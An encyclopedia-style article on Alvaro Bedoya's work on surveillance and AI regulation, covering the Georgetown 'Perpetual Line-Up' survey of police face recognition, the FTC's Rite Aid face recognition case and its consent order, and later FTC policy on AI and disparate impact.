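# Alvaro Bedoya at the Federal Trade Commission: AI, surveillance and removal from office

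## The FTC, Bedoya's path to it, and the 2016 survey of police face recognition

Alvaro Bedoya is an American privacy lawyer who became a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, in May 2022. President Trump removed him in March 2025. Bedoya called the removal unlawful and resigned that June. Before joining the FTC, he founded the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law in Washington, where he co-wrote the first national survey of police face recognition. Face recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images to find a likely match.

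AI spread into shops and workplaces during Bedoya's term, when the United States had no general law on AI and the FTC had to rely on older statutes. Bedoya (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, told a House subcommittee that these statutes applied broadly, since "there is no AI exception to the law". The FTC had already applied that view in its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its stores.

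### The agency and its powers

Congress founded the FTC in 1914. Five commissioners lead the agency, each nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate for a seven-year term. No more than three may belong to the same party, and the president chooses one of the five as chair. The statute allows the president to remove a commissioner "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Ex'r v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that the president could remove commissioners only on those grounds. That precedent stood throughout Bedoya's time at the agency, and the Court overruled it on June 29, 2026.

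Most of the agency's power over technology companies comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act. The original law banned unfair methods of competition, and in 1938 Congress added a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Deception is the simpler charge and means misleading customers about something that matters to them. "Unfair" was vaguer, and in 1994 Congress wrote a test for it. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The test does not mention any technology. Bedoya told Hendrix (2024), in *FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya on Algorithmic Fairness, Voice Cloning, and the Future*, that the FTC had used Section 5 to fight privacy invasions in a country whose privacy laws each cover a single sector, such as cable television or children's data.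 A first violation usually brings no fine. Most cases end in a consent order, a binding settlement in which a company accepts duties, usually without admitting the allegations. A company that breaks the order does face fines.

### From the Senate to Georgetown

Bedoya came to technology policy by accident. He was born in Lima, grew up in upstate New York, studied at Harvard and Yale, and cared mostly about labour and voting rights. His college thesis was about Peruvian sheep herders in California and Nevada, and his first legal job was with migrant farmworkers in Florida. In July 2009 he joined the staff of Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, on Franken's first day in the Senate. The lawyers in the office divided up the subjects, and nobody wanted privacy, so Bedoya got it. When the Senate Judiciary Committee set up a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law in 2011, he became its first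 chief counsel and worked on National Security Agency surveillance, location tracking and face recognition.

Bedoya told Hendrix that privacy reminded him of labour disputes, with many scattered people on one side and concentrated power on the other. After Edward Snowden leaked documents on government surveillance in 2013, Bedoya expected Congress to ask how that surveillance affected religious and racial minorities. It never did, and he counted himself among those who had failed to raise the matter. Reading the hearing transcripts after he left, he was struck that the country had been arguing about racial justice and surveillance in the same years, but the Senate had never connected the two. He decided to work on what surveillance means for people who have little influence and "who may be unpopular or unliked, depending on who's in power".

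The Georgetown centre, which Bedoya set up in 2014, made this its focus. Silicon Flatirons' speaker biography, *Alvaro Bedoya*, describes that focus as "the color of surveillance", meaning the uneven burden of surveillance on people of colour, immigrants and other marginalised groups.

### The Perpetual Line-Up

The centre published its best-known work, *The Perpetual Line-Up*, on October 18, 2016. In it, Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle (2016) tried to establish which state and local police forces had face recognition, whose photographs they searched and what rules they followed. Clare Garvie was an associate at the centre and Jonathan Frankle was its staff technologist. According to HKS Spotlight's case study of the project, *Perpetual Line-Up*, earlier warnings about the technology had rested on anecdote or on "the occasional statistic buried deep in a government report".

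The team sent public records requests to 106 agencies: the 50 largest police forces in the country, and others that news stories, press releases or other public sources had linked to face recognition. Ninety gave substantive answers, which included more than 15,000 pages of records. Fifteen never replied, and the New York police refused. At least 52 agencies were using face recognition or had acquired it at some point, and eight of those had since given it up. Because the team had sought out likely users, 52 out of 90 is not a good estimate of how common the technology was among American police in general. The team estimated that more than one in four agencies nationwide could run searches, on their own system or someone else's.

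*The Perpetual Line-Up* is best known for its estimate of the share of American adults whose photographs police could search. The records showed 19 agencies in eight states searching driver's licence and ID photos. The report added states from a 2016 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and from earlier press reports that the team could verify, for a total of 26 states. Those states had 117,673,662 adult licensed drivers in 2014, equal to 48% of the Census Bureau's figure of 245,273,438 adults nationwide. Newspapers had named four more states that the team could not confirm, and including them would have raised the share to 53%. The centre later wrote, on Georgetown Law's web page for the report, of "more than half" of adults, which is true only if the unconfirmed states are counted. Both percentages cover people whose photographs police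 could search, whether or not police had investigated them, and describe 2014 to 2016, not today.

### How a driver ends up in a line-up

Suppose a camera films a robbery. An officer takes a still from the video and submits it to a system that holds the state's licence photos. The software finds the face in the still, then scales and rotates it to a standard position. It converts features such as eye position or skin texture into numbers, compares these with the numbers for each stored face, and gives each pair a similarity score. The system returns either the few photos with the highest scores or all those above some threshold, not a definite match. An officer then looks through these "candidates" and decides whether to visit any of the people shown.

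In an ordinary line-up, a witness looks at a handful of people, one of whom the police already suspect. Here the software has compared the robber's face with those of the state's drivers, almost none of whom are suspected of anything. They gave their photos to get a license, and they do not hear about the search. The line-up is "perpetual" because their photos stay in the database and are included in the next search too. Garvie and colleagues considered this a break with the past because FBI fingerprint and DNA databases had consisted mainly of records from arrests and investigations. Mug shot databases are narrower, but they too include people whose charges prosecutors later dropped.

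The size of the database matters as much as the quality of the software. The following calculation is hypothetical. Take 10 million licence photos, and software that wrongly accepts one pair of different people in every 100,000 it compares. The expected number of false matches, results that treat two different people as the same person, is the size of the database multiplied by that rate:

10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100

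If the robber has a licence in the state and the software finds the photo, the officer has 101 candidates, one of them right. If the robber lives elsewhere, all 100 candidates are wrong. Software a hundred times more accurate, with one error in 10 million comparisons, would still produce one false match per search on average. Real systems often shorten the list, which makes the number of false matches harder to see. The FBI's own database returned between two and 50 candidates per search in 2016, but even a short list can consist entirely of the wrong people. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches, but the software then misses the right person more often.

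### Accuracy, bias and oversight in 2016

Only two agencies, the San Francisco police and South Sound 911 near Seattle, had made buying face recognition software conditional on accuracy tests or thresholds. The vendor FaceFirst advertised an identification rate above 95% but disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its contract with the San Diego authorities. Police forces relied on officers to catch the software's errors, though there was little evidence that this worked. In a study of Australian passport staff, reviewers with little training were right only half the time, no better than students, while trained examiners did about 20% better. Garvie and colleagues found eight systems in which specialists screened the results before officers saw them.

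The main evidence of racial bias in "The Perpetual Line-Up" was a 2012 study, co-written by an FBI expert, that tested three commercial algorithms on mug shots from Pinellas County, Florida. All three were 5 to 10% less accurate on Black faces than on white ones. One failed to find the right person 11% of the time for white subjects and 19% for Black subjects. These errors were misses, not false matches, and a miss in itself lets a guilty person go. "The Perpetual Line-Up" inferred that misses could also put innocent people under suspicion, because when a system always returns a fixed number of candidates, ranking the right person too low moves others up the list. The inference is reasonable, but nobody had yet measured the effect on police searches. The report also argued that a mug shot database would contain far too many Black people however well the algorithm performed. In Minnesota,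 Black people made up 5.4% of the population and 24.5% of those arrested in 2014. Engineers at two leading vendors told the report's team that they ran no explicit tests for racial bias.

Oversight was weakest for the searches that covered the most people. Ten of the 29 agencies that searched mug shots clearly required some suspicion of the individual before a search, compared with three of the 24 that searched licence photos. No agency produced a record of a warrant requirement. Four of the 52 agencies had published their rules, nine indicated that they audited searches for misuse, and only the Michigan State Police sent documents proving that the audits took place. The Pinellas County sheriff's system handled about 8,000 searches a month, and Sheriff Bob Gualtieri said "No, not really" when the team asked whether his office audited them.

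Given all this, the remedy was fairly mild. The authors called police use of face recognition inevitable and wrote that they did not aim to stop it. They drafted a model law for Congress or a state legislature, with the Wiretap Act of 1968 as its pattern:

- For mug shots, an officer would need reasonable suspicion. If the officer had not met the person face to face, the suspected offence would also have to carry more than a year in prison. Every six months the database's custodian would delete people whom courts had not convicted.
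- For licence photos, police would need a judge's order, based on probable cause and on one of the serious offences in the Wiretap Act, after other methods had failed or looked hopeless. Licensing offices would post notices telling drivers about the searches.
- Live scanning of crowds would need a court order too, and only a life-threatening emergency would justify one.

A note in the draft explained how to ban searches of licence photos altogether, for legislators who wanted to go further.

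### What police and industry replied

The police case for face recognition began with its results, and Garvie and colleagues themselves described one success. A State Department official found Neil Stammer, a fugitive wanted for child abuse and kidnapping, in Nepal after 14 years by running wanted posters through a passport fraud system. Nobody could tell how typical this case was. Between 2011 and 2015, the FBI's face recognition unit ran 36,420 searches of state licence and mug shot databases, and 210 of them, or 0.6%, produced likely candidates. The FBI did not report how many of those candidates were the right person, so the figures cannot establish that the searches were either very useful or very harmful.

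ABA Journal's *Facial recognition may be unreliable*, citing National Public Radio, reported that the FBI responded to concerns about accuracy by saying it used the software for investigations, not for positive identification. Most agencies with written rules took the same position, and even an engineer behind a leading algorithm did not want anyone jailed on the basis of its results alone. This partly answers the objection, because a wrong lead does little damage if a detective quickly discards it. But the defence depends on what officers do with a lead, and few agencies trained them for this or checked afterwards.

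Gualtieri defended the use of licence photos by arguing that people choose to hand them over, since "Driving is a privilege." The report said that a licence is hardly optional in much of rural America, and that few applicants could guess how else their photos would be used. A Seattle police leaflet assured the public that the software "does not see race". The two vendors relied on varied training photos to prevent bias, but neither had tested whether this worked.

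Civil rights groups were much harsher. Dozens signed a letter stating that safeguards "appear to be virtually nonexistent", according to The Intercept's *Study Lack of Face Recognition Oversight Threatens Privacy of Millions* (2016). They asked the Justice Department to investigate whether police face recognition had a disparate impact on communities of colour. EFF, a digital rights group, blamed both vendors and police for playing down the accuracy problem.

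### What followed

Politicians of both parties took up the findings at once. The centre's press release, *Half of All American Adults are in a Police Face Recognition Database* (Georgetown Law, 2016), listed Franken and Jason Chaffetz, a Utah Republican, among those calling for reform. Chaffetz chaired the House Oversight Committee, where Bedoya testified at a hearing in March 2017. That year a Maryland legislator introduced a bill to regulate the technology, and Vermont's attorney general stopped the state's motor vehicle department from running face searches, which Vermont law appeared to forbid. Bedoya later said the survey had "spurred congressional investigations and state legislation".

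Congress never passed the federal version of the model law. In 2016 the FBI's face recognition unit could search 411.9 million photos, with 16 states taking part. By May 2019 it could search 641 million, with 21 states taking part, according to footnote4a's Substack essay *Eighteen Years of Nightly Lineups*. Cities and states passed their own laws instead. San Francisco banned police use of face recognition in 2019. Washington State passed a general law in 2020, and Maine followed in 2021 with one of the strictest, which limits searches to serious crimes and requires probable cause. Maryland passed its own in 2024. No state had a comprehensive law in 2016, but by the end of 2024 about fifteen limited police use in some way.

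The software became much more accurate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that tests it, reported in 2018 that the best algorithm failed to find the right face in 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photos, against 4% for the best in 2014. A year later NIST published the test of racial bias that the Georgetown team had asked for. It covered 189 algorithms and, unlike the 2012 study, measured false matches directly. When comparing one photo with another, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, though the gap was much smaller in some of the most accurate algorithms. The survey's general accuracy figures are therefore out of date, but the NIST test supported its suggestion of racial bias, which had gone beyond the evidence available in 2016.

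In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft of watches he had not committed. The Michigan State Police had run a face recognition search on a blurred video still and got back an old driver's licence photo of Williams, which its examiners labelled as a lead only. A detective then showed the photo to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and the contractor picked it out. The Georgetown team had singled out Michigan's audits and trained examiners for praise. In a 2024 settlement Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

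Live scanning, which in 2016 existed mostly in purchase plans, has since come into use. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that New Orleans police had for two years received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 face recognition cameras, although a city ordinance restricted them to searches for particular suspects in violent crimes. The police chief had paused the alerts that April. Also in 2025, federal immigration officers began to use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares the face of someone they stop with government photo databases. Bulk searches of licence photos also continue. The state transport department system described in footnote4a scans faces every night to flag possible fraud, and investigators act on its results without a warrant.

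### The confirmation

President Biden nominated Bedoya in September 2021 for the seat of Rohit Chopra, who was leaving to head the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Chopra's departure left the commission with two Democrats and two Republicans, so its chair, Lina Khan, needed the nominee's vote for a majority. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee objected mainly to Bedoya's social media posts, including attacks on Trump and on ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, and doubted that someone so partisan would work with Republican colleagues. The committee's vote tied on December 1, 2021, and again on March 3, 2022, so the full Senate had to vote to discharge the nomination from the committee, which it did on March 30. On May 11, 2022, the Senate confirmed Bedoya by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie, for a term that would run until September 2026.

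## The Rite Aid case: treating a harmful algorithm as an unfair practice

On December 19, 2023, nineteen months after the Senate confirmed Bedoya, the FTC (2023) sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in a federal court in Pennsylvania and announced a settlement the same day. Rite Aid had used face recognition from about 2012 to 2020 to pick out suspected shoplifters among its customers. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the FTC described the case as its first enforcement action over alleged discrimination by automated decision-making. The account below rests on the FTC's allegations, which Rite Aid disputed and no court ruled on because the case settled.

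### Enrolments and alerts

Rite Aid worked with two outside vendors to build a database of "persons of interest", mostly people it suspected of crimes in its shops. Each entry, or enrolment, held a photo and, where known, a name, a year of birth and a note of what the person had supposedly done. Many photos came from security cameras or employees' phones. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they enrolled at least tens of thousands of people. The company generally kept the photos indefinitely.

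Cameras captured customers as they came in, and the software compared their faces with the enrolled photos. If a similarity score passed a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees got an alert on their work phones with both photos and an instruction. The alert generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a marginal one. For most enrolments the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Rite Aid's policy was for employees to call out the enrolled person's name first, but by July 2020 most enrolments had no name.

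Rite Aid's system ran a new search for every customer, so the opportunities for a false match grew with the number of shoppers. A police search of licence photos, by contrast, starts with one image from one crime.

### The false matches

Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, although they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts. Much of the other evidence was geographical. In those months, more than 5,000 alerts came from shops over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. More than 2,000 came so soon after an alert at a distant shop for the same enrolment that one person could hardly have caused both. One enrolment set off over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops across the country. Another, from the Bronx, produced over 1,000 alerts between mid-May and July 2020, nearly 5% of the chain's total for that period.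 More than 99% of that enrolment's alerts came from shops in or near Los Angeles.

These figures do not give an error rate, because some shoplifters travel and nobody recorded how most alerts turned out. The FTC treated Rite Aid's failure to track accuracy as part of the offence, since the company kept sending employees after customers without a reasonable basis for thinking that any particular alert was right. Rite Aid had not asked either vendor for accuracy tests, and the first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

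In one of the two best-known incidents in the case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Her mother later told the company that she had taken time off work because the search had upset the girl so badly. In the other, the software matched a Black woman to a photo that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake.

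The evidence of racial bias concerned where Rite Aid used face recognition and how accurate it was. About 80% of its shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where they were not. So customers in those areas were more likely to have their faces scanned, however accurate the software was. The evidence on accuracy was less direct, because the FTC did not give a count of false matches by race or sex. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong, and alerts were more likely to have low scores if they came from shops in mostly Black or Asian areas or were for enrolments with typically feminine names.

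Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about face recognition, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. Its statement, also covered in The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*, described a pilot in a limited number of stores that had ended more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began. The two sides were closer on the number of stores than they sounded. The FTC wrote of "hundreds", but it also called the 130 or so stores in the five-day episode a majority of those using the technology, so the total at that time was below 300, in a chain that had about 2,000 stores in 2023. "Pilot" is harder to accept, because the system ran for years, spread after a trial phase and changed vendors. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid stopped using the system only when it learned that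 press coverage was imminent, which is compatible with the company's dates.

### The unfairness test, element by element

The FTC said Rite Aid acted unfairly by using face recognition software without taking reasonable steps to deal with the risk of false matches. It did not claim that face recognition in shops is unlawful in itself.

An unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury. Rite Aid employees followed customers around shops, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or employers, and sent some away without medicine they needed. A search, a missed prescription and a call to the police are fairly concrete harms, though humiliation is harder to measure than lost money. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC did not have to show that every false match led to a confrontation.

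Rite Aid's customers could not reasonably avoid the harm. The company did not tell them about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it to customers or the media. Customers who did not know about the cameras had no reason to choose another pharmacy, and those who had stolen nothing had no behaviour to correct. In July 2024, Bedoya made the general argument to a House subcommittee that algorithmic unfairness hurts people "invisibly, at scale, and because of who they are", and is therefore unavoidable (*Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya, Federal Trade Commission*, 2024).

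That argument depends mostly on the system being invisible to customers. Scale increases the total injury but doesn't make it harder for any one person to avoid. A chain that put up clear signs would have a better defence, because customers who objected could shop elsewhere, though signs would not help much where the only nearby pharmacy scanned faces. Bedoya also told Hendrix that he distrusted privacy rules built on notice and choice, since "everyone just clicks yes".

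The FTC asserted, without much argument, that the benefits of Rite Aid's system did not outweigh the harm. It gave no estimate of the thefts the system had prevented, and because the case settled, Rite Aid never had to produce one. But the charge concerned missing precautions, so the more relevant benefit is whatever Rite Aid gained by skipping accuracy tests, accepting blurred photos and giving employees at most an hour or two of training, rather than the benefits of face recognition as a whole. A full trial might have complicated this, because a stricter threshold for matches would also have missed more real shoplifters.

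### The consent order

The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance, in its stores or online, for five years. The FTC explained on its business blog that the company also had to delete the photos and videos from the old system and any data, models or algorithms derived from them. In its complaint, the FTC had asked for an injunction and did not name any sum for the customers employees had wrongly stopped.

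Most of the detail concerned what would happen if Rite Aid later adopted any automated biometric security system, whether or not it used faces. The company would have to:

- obtain solid evidence of accuracy before switching the system on, test it every year, and shut it down if it could not control the risks to customers;
- display clear notices, and write individually to people it enrolled or acted against;
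- investigate complaints and answer them in writing;
- delete biometric information within five years, with some exceptions;
- check whether harm fell disproportionately on people by "race, ethnicity, gender, sex, age, or disability, alone or in combination", in the wording that Inside Privacy quoted.

In a 2024 conference interview, State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya*, Bedoya said that the settlement also gave people a chance to contest such systems. The FTC's press release described this part of the order as a complaint procedure covering actions against customers. Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC'S Rite Aid settlement*, a law firm's advice to businesses, went a little further, suggesting that they tell people how to contest the enrolment itself.

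### Why test combinations?

Bedoya told Hendrix that it is easy to hide bias by presenting separate comparisons of Black and white people, men and women, or old and young. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a shop tests its software on 4,000 visits by people who are not in the database, so every match is false.

| False matches | Black shoppers | White shoppers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
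| Women | 18 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 20 in 2,000 (1%) |
| Men | 2 in 1,000 | 18 in 1,000 | 20 in 2,000 (1%) |
| Both sexes | 20 in 2,000 (1%) | 20 in 2,000 (1%) | 40 in 4,000 (1%) |

A test by sex shows that the software wrongly flags 1% of women and 1% of men. A test by race also shows a rate of 1% for each group. Yet the software wrongly flags Black women nine times as often as Black men, and white men nine times as often as white women. Neither test reveals this because the high and low rates average out within each sex and each race.

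In practice, errors rarely cancel out this completely. A test that compares groups by only one category, such as race or gender, more often shows a gap but understates it for the worst-affected group. Bedoya cited *Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of software that classifies faces by gender. Every tool did better on men than on women and better on lighter faces than on darker ones, and the results were worst for darker-skinned women.

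Testing for combinations of traits, such as race and sex, needs far more data. With 100 visits per group instead of 1,000, the same software would produce about two false matches among Black women and probably none among Black men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding age and disability divides the sample into still smaller groups.

### Hiring, housing, credit and health care

Bedoya wanted other companies to treat the order as a baseline. He believed Section 5 already requires companies to take reasonable measures to identify and prevent foreseeable harms when they automate important decisions about people's lives that could cause substantial injury. He told Hendrix he cared about systems that set someone's pay, decide who can rent a home or determine what an insurer will cover, and much less about whether software that models glasses on his face makes mistakes.

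Bedoya told the subcommittee that conduct like Rite Aid's might be pervasive. Some résumé-screening models, trained on a mostly male workforce, had rejected women for spurious reasons. Advertising platforms had steered housing advertisements away from people based on sex and estimated race. A lender had used pricing models to charge applicants from historically Black colleges more to refinance a student loan than similar applicants from elsewhere. In the interview with Hendrix, he added the case of Gary Bent, a physicist with recurring melanoma whose insurer refused to pay for the rehabilitation his surgeon had prescribed. Senator Richard Blumenthal alleged that the refusal was based on an algorithm's recommendation.

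These examples support Bedoya's worry about hidden decisions better than they support his reading of the law. Rejected applicants rarely learn that software turned them down, so they are about as unable to avoid the harm as Rite Aid's customers were. But his evidence for the first three examples came from a Reuters report, a Justice Department settlement and a study by a borrowers' group, not from FTC cases under Section 5. The unfairness test also concerns injury to consumers, and a borrower fits that term more easily than a job applicant does.

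### How much the settlement could establish

Bedoya told Hendrix that the FTC had applied the unfairness test to the system and said, "This is illegal." At State of the Net the same month, he reminded the audience that he was describing allegations in a settlement. This more careful description is the right one, because the order bound only Rite Aid and another retailer could still ask a court to reject the FTC's theory.

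He also said that the commission had spoken "unanimously". The vote was 3–0, but all three commissioners were Democrats (Khan, Rebecca Slaughter and Bedoya himself), so it was not evidence of agreement between the parties. According to JD Supra's *FTC's 20th Public Meeting*, by May 2023, after the Republican Christine Wilson had left, the agency had no Republican commissioners for the first time in decades. That same month, the three Democrats had set out their approach to biometric technology in *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act*.

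Bedoya told Hendrix that investigations take time and that the FTC could not cover everything, so he hoped companies with similar systems would read the order and change their practices without a lawsuit. At State of the Net, he said the United States spends a small fraction of what its peers spend per person on privacy enforcement. The Rite Aid case illustrates the difficulty, since the company said it had already switched the system off when the FTC began to investigate.

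### The order and the theory after 2024

The district court's order is dated February 26, 2024, and Bedoya told Congress that the settlement became final that March. Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months before the settlement. It filed again in May 2025, with about 1,245 shops left, according to Fox Business' *Rite Aid closes down all remaining stores after bankruptcy*. Redmond (2025) reported in *Rite Aid closes all stores nationwide for good* that all of them had closed by October 6, 2025. The ban would have run until early 2029, so the chain closed without ever trying the rules for a new system, including the tests for bias, in its shops.

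In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The first result, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, came in December 2025, when the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* names two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman, and Mark Meador. Christopher Mufarrige, who headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". That reasoning does not invalidate the Rite Aid case, in which the FTC had alleged actual searches, expulsions and calls to the police.

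A disparate-impact claim challenges a practice that burdens one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. On August 7, 2026, the FTC announced that it would no longer bring such claims, or claims of "unfair discrimination". Ferguson argued that they impose liability without evidence of intent and push businesses to make race-based decisions to protect themselves, according to Compliance Alliance's *FTC Ditches 'Disparate Impact'* (2026), a copy of the agency's announcement. He said the FTC had never had the authority to bring them. The agency also modified compliance duties in three Biden-era settlements, according to the law firm Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Abandons "Disparate Impact" as a Basis for Section 5 Claims* gave a 2022 case against the car dealer Passport Automotive as an example of the old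 approach.

A month earlier the FTC had proposed using Section 5 in nearly the opposite way from Bedoya. Under its draft policy, AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the draft cited Colorado's AI law as one that might push companies to suppress accurate outputs for fear of disparate-impact liability, and treated the law as invalid wherever it conflicted with Section 5. The ACLU (2026) objected that the FTC was trying to hold companies liable for attempting to comply with state anti-discrimination laws.

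Much of the Rite Aid theory does not depend on disparate impact, because a mistaken search injures an 11-year-old girl regardless of her race. An FTC that accepted Ferguson's view could still charge a retailer with acting on alerts it had never checked. Mandatory testing for bias is harder to reconcile with the new policy. Defenders of testing could answer that a high rate of false matches for Black women is a product defect, and that better photos or software would fix it without treating anyone differently by race. The August policy did not amend the 1994 statute, so a later commission could return to Bedoya's reading, but it would have no court ruling from the Rite Aid case to rely on because the case settled.

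## Bedoya on generative AI, chatbots, children's data and workers

On April 2, 2025, weeks after Trump removed him, Bedoya testified about AI before a House subcommittee on regulation and antitrust. He warned that deals between cloud companies and AI developers could shut out startups, and he rejected the idea that AI was unregulated. He was most worried about workers, who might have to train the software that replaces them. He called competition between AI and workers "the most important challenge we face today".

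Much of the testimony dealt with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. At State of the Net in February 2024, Bedoya had emphasized simpler software that makes decisions about people, such as Rite Aid's, just as much.

### Cloud companies and their AI partners

An AI developer needs chips, data, skilled staff and cloud computing (rented time in someone else's data centres). Bedoya feared that powerful companies could keep startups from getting these. His main evidence was the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In January 2024 the commission had ordered the five companies to answer questions under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study businesses without accusing them of anything.

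The cloud companies invested billions in the developers, and the developers promised to spend billions on their investors' cloud services. The staff collected these figures from public sources:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's cloud spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment after the latest $4 billion investment |
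| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The staff called this "circular spending" and thought it might limit what the investors stood to lose. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

Although the cloud companies were building their own AI models, they also got a share of revenue and access to technical and financial information about the developers. At least one contract effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Leaving a partner could also be slow. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and still seemed to be moving 17 months later. In return, the developers got discounted computing and a route to the cloud companies' business customers.

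The evidence about startups was thinner. One cloud company wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing but could not sign long contracts. Bedoya quoted this to the subcommittee without mentioning that it dated from 2023, or that the FTC staff did not know whether this had since changed. Computing was still scarce in 2024, when Microsoft and Amazon told investors that they were short of AI capacity. But a chip shortage would hurt startups even if no cloud company owned part of an AI developer. The staff suggested that a cloud company might favour its partner over other customers, but reported no case of this.

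The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but objected to its section on possible effects on competition, which contains the material on startups. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism", arguing that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions. He still shared the underlying worry and wanted the FTC to ensure that large technology companies did not control AI innovators in order to blunt competition.

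Bedoya compared the partnerships to health care, where insurers, pharmacy middlemen and pharmacies had combined, promising great benefits. A separate FTC staff report had found that this may have led to much higher prices for some cancer drugs. The comparison is loose, since Amazon and Google held only non-voting shares in Anthropic and had not taken it over. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* still described the significance of the partnerships study as uncertain.

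### Is AI unregulated?

Bedoya told the subcommittee that Section 5 covers companies that make, sell or use AI. The idea that AI is unregulated "just sounds right", he said, because the technology is new and the laws are old, but he thought it mostly helped companies that had no interest in complying. A seller that exaggerates what its AI can do deceives customers, as it would with any other product. The FTC had acted on this basis against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and against a scheme that promised passive income from AI-powered online shops and allegedly cost consumers at least $25 million. A company that uses AI can also injure people unfairly, as the FTC alleged Rite Aid had done.

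Bedoya's lesson for AI companies from the case over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, was that "Training AI is no excuse to break the law." In May 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely by default. They also alleged that Amazon did not delete all of children's data when parents asked, and apparently kept the transcripts. According to the FTC, one of Amazon's reasons for keeping the recordings was to improve its voice recognition algorithm. The settlement required Amazon to delete children's recordings and associated data.

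The case supports that lesson, but Amazon's alleged duty to delete the recordings came largely from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which protects children under 13. If a company keeps an adult's recordings to train its software, the FTC usually has to prove deception or substantial injury under Section 5. Bedoya knew about such gaps. He told Hendrix that he supported a comprehensive privacy law and told the subcommittee that existing laws needed updating. His claim that AI companies are not exempt from the law is easier to defend than a claim that the law is adequate.

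### Rytr and AI-written reviews

It is harder to say when an AI company should be held responsible for what its customers do. The FTC reached a settlement with Rytr in 2024 but later cancelled it. Rytr sold a writing assistant with more than 40 functions, for drafting text such as emails and song lyrics. One function, "Testimonial & Review", wrote product reviews from a few keywords or a product's name. Subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews.

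In September 2024 the FTC alleged that reviews generated by Rytr's service contained specific details the user had never entered, so they would almost certainly be false if anyone published them. It charged Rytr with giving subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, a theory that goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about clothes falsely labelled as wool. It also charged that offering the service was unfair because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. The FTC did not accuse Rytr itself of misleading anyone. The commission voted 3–2, with Bedoya in the majority and Ferguson and Holyoak against, National Law Review reported. It split the same way that December over the final order, which, according to the FTC, barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose.

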